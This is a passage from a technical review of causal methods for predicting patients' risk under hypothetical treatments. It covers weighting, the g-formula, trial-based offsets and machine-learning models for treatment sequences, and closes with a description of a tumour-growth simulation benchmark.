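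An ordinary regression of this form would not remove the confounding by later cholesterol readings. Adding the readings as predictors would exclude from the estimate the part of the statin's benefit that comes from lowering cholesterol. A marginal structural model leaves the readings out of the regression and uses them only to calculate the weights.

Sperrin and colleagues used stabilised weights, which vary less than the simple kind. For each year, the weight is

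P(treatment received | past treatment, X₀) / P(treatment received | past treatment, X₀, later measurements),

and the developer multiplies these ratios over the years. In the cholesterol example, 80% of all 1,000 people stayed untreated, so the weights would be 0.8/0.4 = 2 and 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. The estimate is still 8%. But the weights do not correct for confounding by anything that appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Every variable in the numerator must therefore also be a predictor in the finished model.

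Sperrin and colleagues fitted such a model to the English primary care records of almost 3 million people, with risk factors updated every year for up to ten years. They treated each year of each person's follow-up as a separate observation, and the weights also adjusted for people who left the database. They estimated that starting a statin lowered the odds of cardiovascular disease by only about 10%, compared with the 25% reduction in risk found in trials. Part of the difference may be due to people who stopped taking their tablets, because the researchers counted everyone who started a statin as a user from then on. Doctors may also have prescribed statins for reasons that the records did not capture, in which case the model's predictions of risk without treatment are probably too low.

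Weighting requires a correct model of how doctors choose treatments and dated records of everything that influences their choice. Its main practical weakness is that a few patients with very large weights can dominate the results.

### Simulating patients with the g-formula

Developers can use the g-formula to model how patients' health changes over time and then simulate what would happen under a fixed treatment rule. *Predicting counterfactual risks under hypothetical treatment strategies* (Dickerman, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2022) applies it to five-year mortality among people with HIV in the US veterans' health system. The researchers were concerned that a score developed while doctors reserved antiretroviral drugs for the sickest patients might fail once everyone could have them. Collecting five-year outcomes under the new policy would take five years.

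The study included 6,707 people who entered between 2000 and 2012. They were at least 35 years old, had never had AIDS or taken antiretroviral drugs, and had a CD4 count of 500 or less. CD4 cells are immune cells that HIV destroys, so a low count means more advanced disease. Almost all were men, and their average age was 50. Over five years, 994 people died and 2,364 dropped out of follow-up.

The researchers began with a conventional model, a logistic regression with the LASSO, which shrinks coefficients towards zero and drops weak predictors. They fitted it to 80% of the patients whose outcome they knew and tested it on the rest. It was well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.71.

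They then defined three strategies:

- Start antiretroviral treatment immediately.
- Start when the CD4 count falls below 350 or the patient develops AIDS.
- Never start.

Patients had three months to begin treatment once a strategy called for it, and they stayed on it afterwards. The researchers included "never start" as an extreme case, not as a realistic policy.

To simulate these strategies, they first divided the real follow-up into about 286,000 person-months and fitted a regression for each thing that could change from month to month. One regression estimated the probability of death that month. Others predicted whether a clinic measured the CD4 count and the amount of virus in the blood, what the results were, and whether the patient developed AIDS. Each used the patient's characteristics and earlier history.

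The simulation started from the real characteristics of all 6,707 people. Each month, it drew new measurements at random from the fitted regressions, set treatment according to the strategy, and randomly determined whether each person died. Under the delayed strategy, for example, a simulated patient whose CD4 count fell to 340 would start treatment within three months. Nobody dropped out. Running the simulation once per strategy produced three datasets that started with the same people but differed in their later treatment.

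This procedure handles variables that both influence treatment and respond to it. In the fitted regressions, starting treatment directly lowered the monthly odds of death by about 46%. It also raised the CD4 count, which lowered the odds of death in later months. The simulation includes both effects, whereas a regression that held the CD4 count fixed would include only the direct effect.

Finally, the researchers fitted a LASSO model to each simulated dataset, using only information available at the start. All three models selected age, CD4 count, viral load and past hepatitis C infection. The published coefficients give the following risks for someone with average age, CD4 count and viral load, no history of hepatitis C, and an HIV diagnosis more than a year old.

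| Treatment condition | Five-year risk of death |
|---|---|
| Current care (conventional model) | 18% |
| Start immediately | 13% |
| Start at a CD4 count below 350 or AIDS | 14% |
| Never start | 31% |

The conventional model ranked the simulated patients by risk about as well as before, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.73, but it overestimated risk under the two strategies that used treatment and underestimated it under "never start". This was partly because low CD4 counts had prompted doctors to treat, which weakened the link between low counts and death in the real records. A CD4 count one standard deviation lower multiplies the odds of death by 1.41 in the conventional model, compared with 1.63 in the model for "never start".

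The three new models were well calibrated, but this is weak evidence for them because Dickerman and colleagues tested them on patients simulated from the same regressions. It shows that the final models summarise the simulation accurately, but not that veterans would really have died at the predicted rates. As a more informative check, the researchers simulated treatment as doctors had actually given it. The conventional model performed about as well on those simulated patients as on real ones, so the regressions reproduced the real data reasonably well. This check cannot detect unmeasured confounding, which causes errors only when treatment departs from actual practice.

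The g-formula needs at least as much data as weighting, and its main weakness is that it requires many models. An error in the regression for CD4 counts affects the predicted treatment, CD4 counts and deaths in every later month. The g-formula also cannot predict risk under a drug that nobody in the data took, which matters in HIV care because the drugs have changed considerably since 2000.

### Using both kinds of model

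A doubly robust estimator combines a treatment model with an outcome model and is consistent if either is correct. For a single treatment decision, the developer calculates

m(X) + [I(A = a) / P(A = a | X)] × (Y − m(X))

for each patient, where m(X) is the outcome model's prediction under treatment a. She then fits the finished score to these values, using only the predictors. The second term corrects the outcome model's errors, using the patients who actually received a.

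In the hospital with 500 severely ill and 500 mildly ill patients, the true untreated risk was 25%. An outcome model that ignores severity would predict 16% for everyone. Among the 100 untreated severe patients, 40 died, 24 more than the 16 the model predicted. Among the 400 untreated mild patients, 40 died, 24 fewer than the 64 it predicted. The weights are 5 and 1.25, so the correction is (24 × 5 − 24 × 1.25)/1,000, or 9 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 16% to 25%. If the outcome model had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero in both groups, and the estimate would still have been 25%. When the outcome model and the weights both omit severity, however, the estimate stays at 16%, so this method does not protect against unmeasured confounding.

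### Joining a risk model to a trial result

Developers can take the treatment effect from trials instead of estimating it from routine records. If a patient's untreated risk is 8% and trials found a risk ratio of 0.75, her risk with treatment is 8% × 0.75 = 6%, and her predicted benefit is 2 percentage points.

Many trials report a hazard ratio or an odds ratio instead, and multiplying the risk by either is wrong. A hazard is the rate of events at a given moment among people who have not yet had one. If treatment multiplies the hazard by a constant ratio, the probability of staying event-free with treatment is the untreated probability raised to the power of that ratio. For an untreated risk of 8% and a hazard ratio of 0.75, the treated risk is 1 − 0.92^0.75, or 6.06%. For an odds ratio, the developer converts the untreated risk to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back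 to a risk. With the same untreated risk and an odds ratio of 0.75, the odds fall from 8/92 = 0.087 to 0.065, and the treated risk is 0.065/1.065, or about 6.1%.

These differences are negligible at 8%, but they grow with the risk.

| Untreated risk | Treated risk, risk ratio 0.75 | Treated risk, hazard ratio 0.75 | Treated risk, odds ratio 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 40% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
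| 80% | 60.0% | 70.1% | 75.0% |

Odds ratios and hazard ratios are also non-collapsible, meaning that they change with the set of predictors even when nothing is confounded. Suppose treatment lowers risk from 80% to 50% in severe cases and from 50% to 20% in mild ones. The odds ratio is 0.25 in both groups. If the groups are equal in size, the overall risk falls from 65% to 35%, for an odds ratio of 0.29. A developer whose model includes severity needs the 0.25, but a trial report may give only the 0.29. Using 0.29 would put the treated risk of a severe case at about 54% instead of 50%. Risk ratios do not have this problem. If treatment halves the risk in every group, it halves the overall risk too. *Causal inference in survival analysis using longitudinal observational data* (2023) notes that hazard ratios also lack a straightforward causal interpretation. After the first events, a hazard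 ratio compares the survivors of two groups, and treatment may have changed who survives.

The starting risk matters as much as the ratio. In the earlier statin example, a standard score gave about 9.6% for a group whose untreated risk was 11%. Multiplying 9.6% by the ratio of 0.75 gives 7.2%, which is lower than the group's 8.25% risk on a statin because the calculation counts part of the drug's benefit twice.

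Xu and colleagues dealt with this by using the trial result when fitting the risk model. They divided each person's follow-up at the date of the first statin prescription and fixed the statin effect after that date at a 25% reduction. A term with a coefficient fixed in advance is called an offset. The software estimates the other coefficients while holding the offset fixed, so data from people who started statins can still help estimate untreated risk. The method doesn't require data on why doctors prescribed statins, but it assumes that the effect is the same however long people have taken them.

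Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, compared intervention effects taken from published research, mostly reviews of trials, with effects estimated from data on 453,451 people in New Zealand's PREDICT cohort. They obtained three relative risks for each of five interventions: one by changing the inputs of the standard model, one by weighting, and one from the published research. They then multiplied each person's predicted risk by the relative risks from weighting or from published research.

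The three methods gave similar relative risks for giving up smoking (0.63, 0.70 and 0.73). For starting blood pressure drugs, the published relative risk was 0.73, but both estimates from the cohort had the drugs raising the risk of cardiovascular disease, with 1.12 from changing the inputs and 1.16 from weighting. Lin and colleagues call this implausible and almost certainly a result of residual confounding. The weighted estimate was also very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.62, partly because it used only the 110,250 people who returned for another assessment within two years. For a patient with a risk of 3.9%, the published ratio gives a risk of about 2.9% with the drugs and the weighted ratio gives about 4.5%, so a doctor who relied on the weighted model would withhold a treatment that works.

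The main weakness of using treatment effects from trials is the assumption that they apply to the people who will use the score. Trial participants may be healthier or take their tablets more reliably, and a five-year trial cannot confirm an effect over ten years. Lin and colleagues also had to use the standard PREDICT risk as the risk without intervention, although many people in the cohort started treatment during follow-up.

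### Models for repeated visits and several treatments

A risk score that uses offsets can still count a drug's benefit twice when a patient returns with lower blood pressure. Sperrin and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of including treatment effects from trials, using the records of 4 million people in the United Kingdom. They illustrate the results with Jane, a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a body mass index of 30.

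A standard model put the ten-year cardiovascular risk of a patient, Jane, at 15.3% without blood pressure drugs and 17.7% with them, which gets the effect of the drugs backwards. The Treatment Offset Model, which holds the drug effect at the value found in trials, gave 17.3% without the drugs and 12.8% with them. If Jane then starts the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120, the same model gives 15.0% without them and 11.1% with them, although her risk on the drugs should have stayed at 12.8%.

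The Unexposed Mediator Model, which keeps using her blood pressure from before treatment, estimated her risk at 17.5% without the drugs and 13.0% with them both times. This approach works for one or two drugs but becomes impractical when many treatments affect many risk factors. Even here, the researchers had to impute untreated blood pressure for more than a third of the people already on blood pressure drugs.

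To cover a wider range of treatments, the Modifiable Risk Factor Model fixes the effects of the risk factors themselves. Each additional 1 mmHg of systolic pressure multiplies the hazard by 1.025, and body mass index and cholesterol have their own multipliers. To predict risk under a drug or a diet, the user enters the risk factor levels it would produce. A fall of 20 mmHg multiplies Jane's hazard by 1/1.025^20, or about 0.61, which lowers her risk from 18.7% to about 12%. If she lost enough weight to reach a body mass index of 25, her risk would be 16.9%, including the effect of the resulting improvements in her blood pressure and cholesterol. The developers need to know how the risk factors affect one another, and the effects must combine without interactions.

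Fixing so many coefficients made the predictions less accurate, raising the average gap between predicted and estimated actual risk from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. The Two-Component Model brought the gap back to 0.1 by using an ordinary predictive model for a patient's risk at the first visit and applying the fixed effects only to later or proposed changes. It estimated Jane's initial risk at 16.9%, falling to 10.7% if drugs lowered her blood pressure to 120. But the software has to store her risk factors from the first visit, and the arbitrary date of that visit influences every later prediction. If her records are lost, or the developers update the model, her predictions have to start again from a new first visit.

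All these accuracy figures depend on the assumption that the imported effects are correct. Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the effects they imported may be incorrect because the source studies adjusted for different predictors.

The four models also start from different risks. For the Treatment Offset and Unexposed Mediator Models, "untreated" means taking no blood pressure drugs for ten years. The other two start from the risk if a patient continues her current use of blood pressure drugs and statins. For Jane, who takes neither, this is her risk if she continues without them, but for a woman already taking both, it is her risk with treatment.

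Neither is quite the same as the risk if a patient does nothing. A developer can define not starting a statin and check it against prescriptions. The absence of a lifestyle intervention is much harder to define or measure, since someone who "does nothing" might keep walking to work or might gradually gain weight. The models also assume that risk factors change after the first visit only because of interventions, so they leave out the rise in blood pressure that many people would have with age. A calculator should therefore state which treatments its starting figure assumes.

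### Building the model inside a trial

With the individual records of a randomised trial, a developer can estimate both risks in a single model:

logit P(Y = 1 | X, A) = β₀ + β_X X + β_A A + β_AX (A × X).

A is 1 for people assigned to treatment and 0 for the rest. Entering a patient's characteristics into the model with A = 1 and then with A = 0 gives her predicted risk if she is assigned to treatment and if she is not. Randomisation makes this calculation valid here, although the same calculation fails in routine data.

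Without the last term, the odds ratio is the same for everyone, but the benefit in percentage points still depends on the starting risk. An odds ratio of 0.75 lowers a risk of 8% by 1.9 points and a risk of 40% by 6.7 points. The last term contains the interactions, which allow the relative effect to differ between patients, for example by age. The most flexible option is to fit a separate model to each arm of the trial, which is equivalent to including every possible interaction.

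This flexibility leads easily to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns as if they were real effects. For example, if 8% of the untreated and 6% of the treated die in a trial with 2,000 people in each arm, the estimated benefit is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.6. In a subgroup containing an eighth of the participants, such as women over 70 with diabetes, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between a harm of 2.5 points and a benefit of 6.5, even if the true benefit is exactly 2 points for everyone. A model with many interactions would include some of this noise in its predictions of individual benefit.

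Developers usually penalise the treatment interactions, shrinking them towards zero unless the evidence for them is strong. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* (2020), a review of regression methods for trials, also lists finding subgroups in one dataset and estimating the treatment effects for those subgroups in another. Too much shrinkage will hide real differences between patients, so developers have to weigh that risk against the risk of keeping spurious ones.

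The best-known guidance on predicting how treatment effects vary between patients is the Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement of 2020. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020) explain in *Using Group Data for Individual Patients* that doctors have traditionally applied a trial's average result to every patient, partly because the usual alternative, comparing subgroups one variable at a time, often produces false positives and misses real differences. Each patient also belongs to many subgroups at once, so a 70-year-old woman with diabetes cannot tell whether to follow the result for women, for older people or for people with diabetes. The statement recommends predictions that combine several characteristics.

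The PATH Statement distinguishes risk modelling from effect modelling. In risk modelling, the developer predicts each participant's risk from prognostic factors, without treatment interactions, and then examines how the treatment effect changes with that risk. Effect modelling adds interactions between treatment and patient characteristics. According to *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* (2023), which extends the risk-based approach to routine records, the statement emphasises baseline risk as a robust predictor of treatment effect. Risk modelling is the safer default for a trial of ordinary size because it estimates far fewer quantities, but it will predict the wrong benefit for a patient whose relative treatment effect differs from the average.

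*Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* (2025) applied risk modelling to the Third International Stroke Trial, dividing patients into four groups by predicted risk. It used a risk model fitted to the trial itself, although PATH recommends using a good external model if one exists. One reason is that a model fitted only to the untreated arm also fits chance variation in that arm's outcomes. Untreated patients in the high-risk group will then have had worse outcomes than their true risk would predict, so treatment will seem to help high-risk patients more than it does.

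### What a review of the field found

Lin and colleagues searched two medical databases for papers published by the end of 2019 on predicting health outcomes under hypothetical interventions. The search returned 4,919 papers, and they found another 115 through references and known research groups. Only 13 met their criteria. Ten estimated the treatment effect entirely from observational data, and the other three used effects or data from trials or other outside sources. They excluded studies that aimed only to estimate treatment effects, which removed much of the work on models built from trial data.

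They recommend combining treatment effects from randomised trials, where possible, with risk models built on observational data, because this requires weaker assumptions about confounding. The later New Zealand results on blood pressure drugs support that advice. They suggest marginal structural models for sustained treatments with no suitable trial.

Lin and colleagues also found that few of the methods they reviewed could handle interventions on more than one risk factor, where changing one may affect another, as when people gain weight after they stop smoking. None of the 13 papers covered strategies that respond to a patient's condition, such as starting a drug when a blood test crosses a threshold. Dickerman and colleagues have since modelled such a rule for HIV, and Sperrin and colleagues' 2026 models allow for several interventions at once. Lin and colleagues considered validation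 the most pressing problem. The papers they reviewed had mostly avoided it by checking predictions against outcomes under the treatment patients actually received.

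## Machine-learning models for sequences of treatments

Doctors usually calculate a statin score to make one decision about one drug. In intensive care, they may adjust a patient's fluids, drugs and ventilator every hour, responding each time to measurements that their earlier adjustments have changed. *G-Net* (Li, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Large volumes of fluid raise a septic patient's blood pressure, but too much can build up in her lungs. To choose a plan for the next few hours, her doctor needs predictions based on her record so far and the doses in each plan.

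The same problem arises over months or years in chronic diseases. *Forecasting Treatment Responses Over Time Using Recurrent Marginal Structural Networks* (Lim, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2018) gives the example of asthma. Rescue drugs quickly improve lung function, but doctors prescribe them mostly when lung function is poor, so a naive model can predict that the drugs will make it worse.

For a plan covering the next k time steps, the quantity to estimate is

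E(Y_{t+k}^a | H_t), with a = (a_t, …, a_{t+k−1}).

H_t is the patient's history, meaning every measurement and treatment up to time t, and a is the planned series of treatments. Weighting and the g-formula can both estimate this quantity under consistency and the sequential forms of exchangeability and positivity. With ordinary regressions, the developer has to decide in advance how a long history influences each treatment and outcome, whereas machine-learning models can learn this from the data. Most of these models predict a measurement, such as tumour volume, so the developer has to derive a risk from it, for example by calculating the chance that the measurement will cross a dangerous threshold.

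### The Counterfactual Gaussian Process

*Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) presents a model for records in which measurements and treatments occur at irregular times. The model is based on a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. Given a few readings of a patient's lung capacity, a Gaussian process predicts a curve with an uncertainty band that widens with distance from the readings.

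The timing of entries in a medical record also carries information, since doctors tend to test and treat patients who worry them. Schulam and Saria therefore model measurement times, outcomes and treatments jointly. Given the patient's history, the rate of a particular kind of entry at time t is

λ(t) × p(z_y, z_a | t) × p(y | t, z_y) × p(a | y, t, z_a).

Here λ(t) is the rate at which entries of any kind appear in the record, and z_y and z_a indicate whether an entry includes a measurement, a treatment or both. The measured value is y, and the treatment type is a. The third factor, p(y | t, z_y), is the Gaussian process, which includes the effects of earlier treatments.

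To fit the model, they maximise an adjusted likelihood. For a patient with n entries between time 0 and time T, its logarithm is

Σ log p(y_j | t_j, z_yj) + Σ log [λ(t_j) p(a_j, z_yj, z_aj | t_j, y_j)] − ∫₀ᵀ λ(s) ds.

The first sum measures how well the curves fit the readings. The other two terms measure how well the model explains the timing and choice of entries, and the integral accounts for periods without entries. If the outcome model shares no parameters with the rest, these two terms do not affect the fitted curves, so the developer can leave them out. The adjustment then consists of predicting each reading from the earlier readings and the treatments the patient received. A standard model ignores later treatments, so it averages over what doctors in the training data tended to do. Li and colleagues classify the method as a continuous-time version of the g-formula.

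Besides consistency, the model relies on two assumptions, one of which is a continuous-time version of exchangeability. This assumption holds if, given the recorded history, neither the timing nor the type of entries depends on how the patient would fare under any future treatment.

The other assumption is that measurement times are non-informative, so that a reading is typical of the patient's condition at that time, given the history. If nurses take blood only when a patient seems to be getting worse, and the signs they act on are not in the record, the readings will be worse than her usual level and the fitted curve will be too pessimistic. Data cannot confirm either assumption.

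### Changing the treatment policy in the training data

Schulam and Saria tested the model on simulated patients in hospital for 24 hours. Each patient had a severity marker, with high values indicating good health, and belonged to one of three types: declining, declining and then stabilising, or stable. Treatment raised the marker by a fixed amount for two hours.

The training data were generated under three treatment policies. Patients with lower recent readings were more likely to be treated under policy A, and those with higher readings were more likely to be treated under policy B. At an average recent reading of 1, for example, the chance of treatment at each measurement was 38% under A and 62% under B. Under policy C, the chance of treatment also depended on the patient's type, which was not available to either model, so this policy violated the assumptions.

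The researchers trained a standard model and a counterfactual model on data from each policy. Each model then predicted the marker at 24 hours for the same test patients from their first 12 hours of data. The researchers reversed the predicted marker and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so the resulting risk score ranks patients but is not a probability. For the AUC, they counted a patient as at risk if the marker would have ended below zero without further treatment.

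| Training policy | Model | Average change in score from policy A | Rank agreement with policy A (Kendall's tau) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard | 0 | 1 | 0.853 |
| A | Counterfactual | 0 | 1 | 0.872 |
| B | Standard | 0.083 | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| B | Counterfactual | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| C | Standard | 0.162 | 0.640 | 0.806 |
| C | Counterfactual | 0.128 | 0.562 | 0.829 |

Training under policy B instead of A changed the standard model's score for the same patient by about 8 points out of 100 on average and reversed the order of roughly 7% of patient pairs. The counterfactual model's scores barely changed. A hospital that used the standard model would rank its patients partly by the habits of the doctors in the training data.

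Under policy C, the counterfactual model lost this advantage. Its scores shifted by 13 points, and its ranking was less stable than the standard model's, with about 22% of pairs reversed compared with 18%. It still had the higher AUC.

Both models had the same mathematical form as the simulator, a mixture of three Gaussian processes. This shared form isolates the effect of how each model handles treatment, but it is the most favourable case, since developers never know the true form for real patients.

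### The dialysis demonstration

Schulam and Saria also fitted the model to data on real patients from MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive care records. They selected 428 people with abnormal creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Each had about 34 creatinine readings, and the records included the times of three kinds of dialysis. They used 300 patients to train the model, 50 to choose the number of curve types, and 78 to test it.

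Under the dialysis that patients actually received, predicted creatinine differed from the recorded values by an average of 0.39 units over the first 24 hours and 0.62 over the next 24. Leaving out treatment effects raised these errors by 0.07 and 0.09.

Schulam and Saria then used the model to predict how patients would have fared under different treatments. One patient had improved steadily on roughly daily dialysis, and the model predicted no further improvement if dialysis had stopped early. Another had gone without dialysis for about 100 hours and had not improved, and the model predicted that daily treatment would have lowered the creatinine. These predictions are plausible, but the researchers could discuss them only qualitatively because nobody had observed these patients under the alternative plans. Measuring the predictions' accuracy would have required experimental data from the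 intensive care unit.

The small errors under actual treatment do not make up for this. The model's history contained only creatinine and past dialysis, but doctors also start dialysis because of high potassium or excess fluid. Exchangeability was therefore unlikely to hold, which is a reason to doubt the predictions.

### Learned weights

Later researchers mostly used neural networks, which can process many measurements at once and scale to larger datasets. Lim and colleagues' recurrent marginal structural networks keep the inverse probability weights of a marginal structural model but estimate them with recurrent networks, which update an internal summary of the patient at each time step in the record.

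Training has three steps. First, a set of networks estimates the probability of each treatment, both from past treatments alone and from the full history. The ratio of these probabilities gives the stabilised weight, and similar networks correct for patients who leave the record. Next, an encoder network learns to summarise the history and predict the next outcome, with each patient's error multiplied by their weight. Finally, a decoder network predicts later outcomes from that summary and the planned treatments, without requiring forecasts of future blood tests.

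This design adjusts for time-varying confounding, provided that the history contains the confounders and the estimated probabilities are right. Its weakness, as with other weighting methods, is that some weights can be extreme. Lim and colleagues capped the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which limits the influence of any one patient but leaves some confounding uncorrected.

Li and colleagues also point out that the networks can predict the result of giving a litre of fluid every hour for three hours, but not of giving a litre only in hours when blood pressure is below 65. Doctors mostly follow plans like the latter, which depend on how the patient is doing.

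### Representations that hide the treatment

In *Estimating counterfactual treatment outcomes over time through adversarially balanced representations*, Bica, Alaa and colleagues (2020) designed a counterfactual recurrent network to avoid using weights. It also summarises the patient's history with an encoder. One network uses this summary to predict the outcome, and another uses it to predict which treatment the patient received. Training adjusts the encoder to make the outcome predictions better and the treatment predictions worse. The goal is a balanced representation, a summary whose distribution is the same in every treatment group. Bica and colleagues argue that this removes the association between history and treatment, so the predictions are free of confounding.

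*Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2022) uses transformers, the type of network behind large language models, which handle long histories well. Its model links three transformers, one each for measurements, treatments and outcomes. The model also trains a classifier to predict the treatment from a summary of the patient's history, and adjusts the summary until the classifier gives every treatment about the same probability.

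### The case against balancing

The objection is that a variable that predicts treatment may also be a confounder. In the earlier hospital example, doctors treated mostly severe cases, so severity strongly predicts treatment. A summary that can't be used to predict treatment must therefore leave severity out. The model would then rely on the raw death rates, which make a treatment that halves mortality look slightly harmful.

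*Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) names this error and describes when a representation avoids it. A representation can safely omit noise, or variables that affect only the choice of treatment, such as which doctor was on duty. It is also safe if it is invertible, meaning the original history can be recovered from it. But an invertible representation cannot be balanced if treated and untreated patients have different histories, because it preserves those differences.

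The encoder must also predict the outcome, which discourages it from discarding severity, but how much severity it keeps depends on how the developer weights the two goals. *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training another network to reconstruct patients' measurements from the Causal Transformer's summaries. When confounding was strong, the network failed with the balanced summaries and did much better with summaries from a version trained without balancing. The balanced summaries were also no more alike across treatment groups than the unbalanced ones. In most comparisons, the two models predicted simulated outcomes with similar or better accuracy when the balancing step was removed. Huang and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly treatment depends on history before deciding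 whether to balance.

Some developers had already made balancing optional. *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) describes a network that handles irregular measurement times and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Its main version has no balancing term.

Dropping the step keeps the confounders known at the time of prediction but does not account for those that arise later. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time*, stress that the average outcome under a plan of two or more steps generally differs from the average among people with the same history who happened to follow it. In the earlier example, doctors prescribed statins mostly to the 200 people in 1,000 whose cholesterol had risen. A network fitted to people who stayed untreated would predict a risk of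 6.5% instead of the correct 8%, however many records it had.

Hess and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual recurrent network and the Causal Transformer do not properly adjust for time-varying confounding. They note that balancing was originally a way to reduce random error in small samples. All three developers of the Causal Transformer co-authored this criticism.

### Neural versions of the g-formula

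G-Net, from Li and colleagues, handles later confounders by simulating them. It uses the same step-by-step simulation as Dickerman and colleagues' HIV study, but replaces the regressions with recurrent networks, starts from one patient's history, and averages the outcome over many runs. It adds to each predicted measurement a random error drawn from its errors on patients held out of training. Because each dose can depend on the simulated measurements, G-Net can evaluate a rule such as giving half a litre of fluid whenever mean arterial pressure is below 65.

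G-Net adjusts for every confounder in the recorded history, but it must model the full distribution of those variables at every future step. Hess and colleagues consider this inefficient, since the doctor may want to know only the average outcome. Their IGC-Net instead uses a version of the g-formula that works backwards in time through a series of regressions.

In the statin example, the network would first learn the risk among people who stayed untreated after the check-up, which is 20% for those with raised cholesterol and 5% for those without. It would then assign these risks to all 1,000 people, including those who started a statin, and average them given what was known at the start, which gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. Longer plans need one more regression for each additional step. IGC-Net trains all the steps together, alternately generating these intermediate predictions and learning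 from them. It adjusts for recorded confounders without using weights or simulating blood tests.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

No single design has become standard, and researchers in 2026 still compare new models with those from 2018 to 2022. Some newer models refine these earlier approaches. For example, *DeepBlip* (2025) uses neural networks to fit a structural nested mean model, which divides the effect of a treatment sequence into the contributions of its individual steps. It adjusts for time-varying confounding and is meant for long treatment plans, where products of weights become unstable.

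*CAETC* (2026) still predicts outcomes from a learned summary of the history, but it adds autoencoding, training a network to reconstruct its input. This should make the summary less likely to lose confounders. The method is meant to adjust for confounding, but preserving the history does not by itself deal with confounders that arise later.

A bigger change is to train on simulated patients. Unlike a real patient, a simulated one can be rerun under another treatment to see what happens. In *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction*, Zare, Zare and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on about 2.6 million simulated tasks. Each task had its own randomly generated rules for how measurements change, how treatments work and how doctors choose them, so the training data covered many forms of confounding.

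After this training, a researcher can use the network in a new setting without retraining it. The researcher supplies example records (between 40 and 500 patients in the tests), one patient's history and a planned series of up to five treatments, and the network returns a distribution of outcomes. On simulated benchmarks, it was about as accurate as models trained separately for each benchmark.

This network learned to adjust for confounding only from simulations, so its predictions can be wrong in a hospital whose patients or treatment practices are unlike any that were simulated. Zare and colleagues still assume consistency, positivity and sequential exchangeability. For longer treatment plans, their method feeds the average predicted outcome back into the network at each step and leaves later measurements blank, which only approximates the g-formula. They tested forecasts on real intensive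 care records under the treatments patients actually received, and they warn that good results on this test do not validate estimates of individual treatment effects.

Earlier pretrained causal models handled only one outcome per patient. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) also criticises them for giving an estimate without indicating whether to trust it, and proposes a learned reliability signal. Such a signal might flag a treatment that too few patients received, but it cannot rule out an unrecorded confounder.

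### Patient simulators built on health records

Other researchers train generative models on the records of whole hospitals. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the records of more than 300,000 patients of the University of Tokyo Hospital. The model predicts the next diagnosis, prescription or test result in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word, and repeats this to generate a possible future for the patient.

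The researchers altered the patients' age or test results in 195 COVID-19 admissions from 2023, a year excluded from training, and simulated the following week 256 times for each admission. Raising C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, increased both simulated deaths and prescriptions of the antiviral drug remdesivir. Raising creatinine increased deaths but reduced remdesivir prescriptions, in line with advice to use the drug cautiously in people with poor kidney function.

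The remdesivir results show that the model simulates doctors' decisions as well as patients' outcomes. Its predictions are therefore forecasts under current care, like those of a standard risk score, even though Akagi and colleagues call them counterfactual. A similar simulator trained on the 1990s pneumonia records would probably have reproduced both the intensive care that patients with asthma received and their low death rate. Akagi and colleagues did not simulate alternative treatments, which they say would require "robust causal simulation modeling".

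*Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) also treats counterfactual prediction from observational data as a separate field from forecasting. Its model generates patient histories for a chosen treatment in a controlled simulation, but it only forecasts for real patients.

*EHRWorld* (2026) describes its simulator, which responds to a series of clinical interventions, as "fully causal". Like G-Net, the simulator lets the user set the treatments, and its results could be valid if the records contained every important reason for doctors' decisions. Accepting treatments as inputs does not ensure that the records meet this condition. Unless the developers can defend the condition for a particular treatment, the simulator's output is best read as a forecast for the kind of patient who usually receives that treatment.

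## Tests on simulated and semi-synthetic patients

Developers usually test models for treatment sequences on simulated patients or on semi-synthetic data, which combine real patient characteristics with simulated treatments or outcomes. Real records do not include outcomes under treatments the patient did not receive, but developers can rerun a simulated patient under any treatment.

### The tumour-growth simulator

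The most common test for treatment sequences simulates lung cancer. Geng and colleagues published the underlying model in 2017, and Lim and colleagues made it a benchmark a year later. In the version that Melnychuk and colleagues used, a tumour of volume Y_t has the following volume the next day:

Y_{t+1} = Y_t × [1 + ρ log(K / Y_t) − β_c C_t − (α_r d_t + β_r d_t²) + ε_t].

The term with ρ makes the tumour grow, and this growth slows as the tumour approaches a maximum size K. C_t is the amount of chemotherapy drug in the body, d_t is the day's dose of radiation, and ε_t is random noise of about 1%. Zare and colleagues specify that each chemotherapy dose adds 5 units of drug, half of which remains a day later, so a patient treated two days in a row has 7.5 units on the second day. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to each treatment.

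Larger tumours make treatment more likely. The chance of each treatment on a given day is

σ(γ × (D / D_max − 1/2)),

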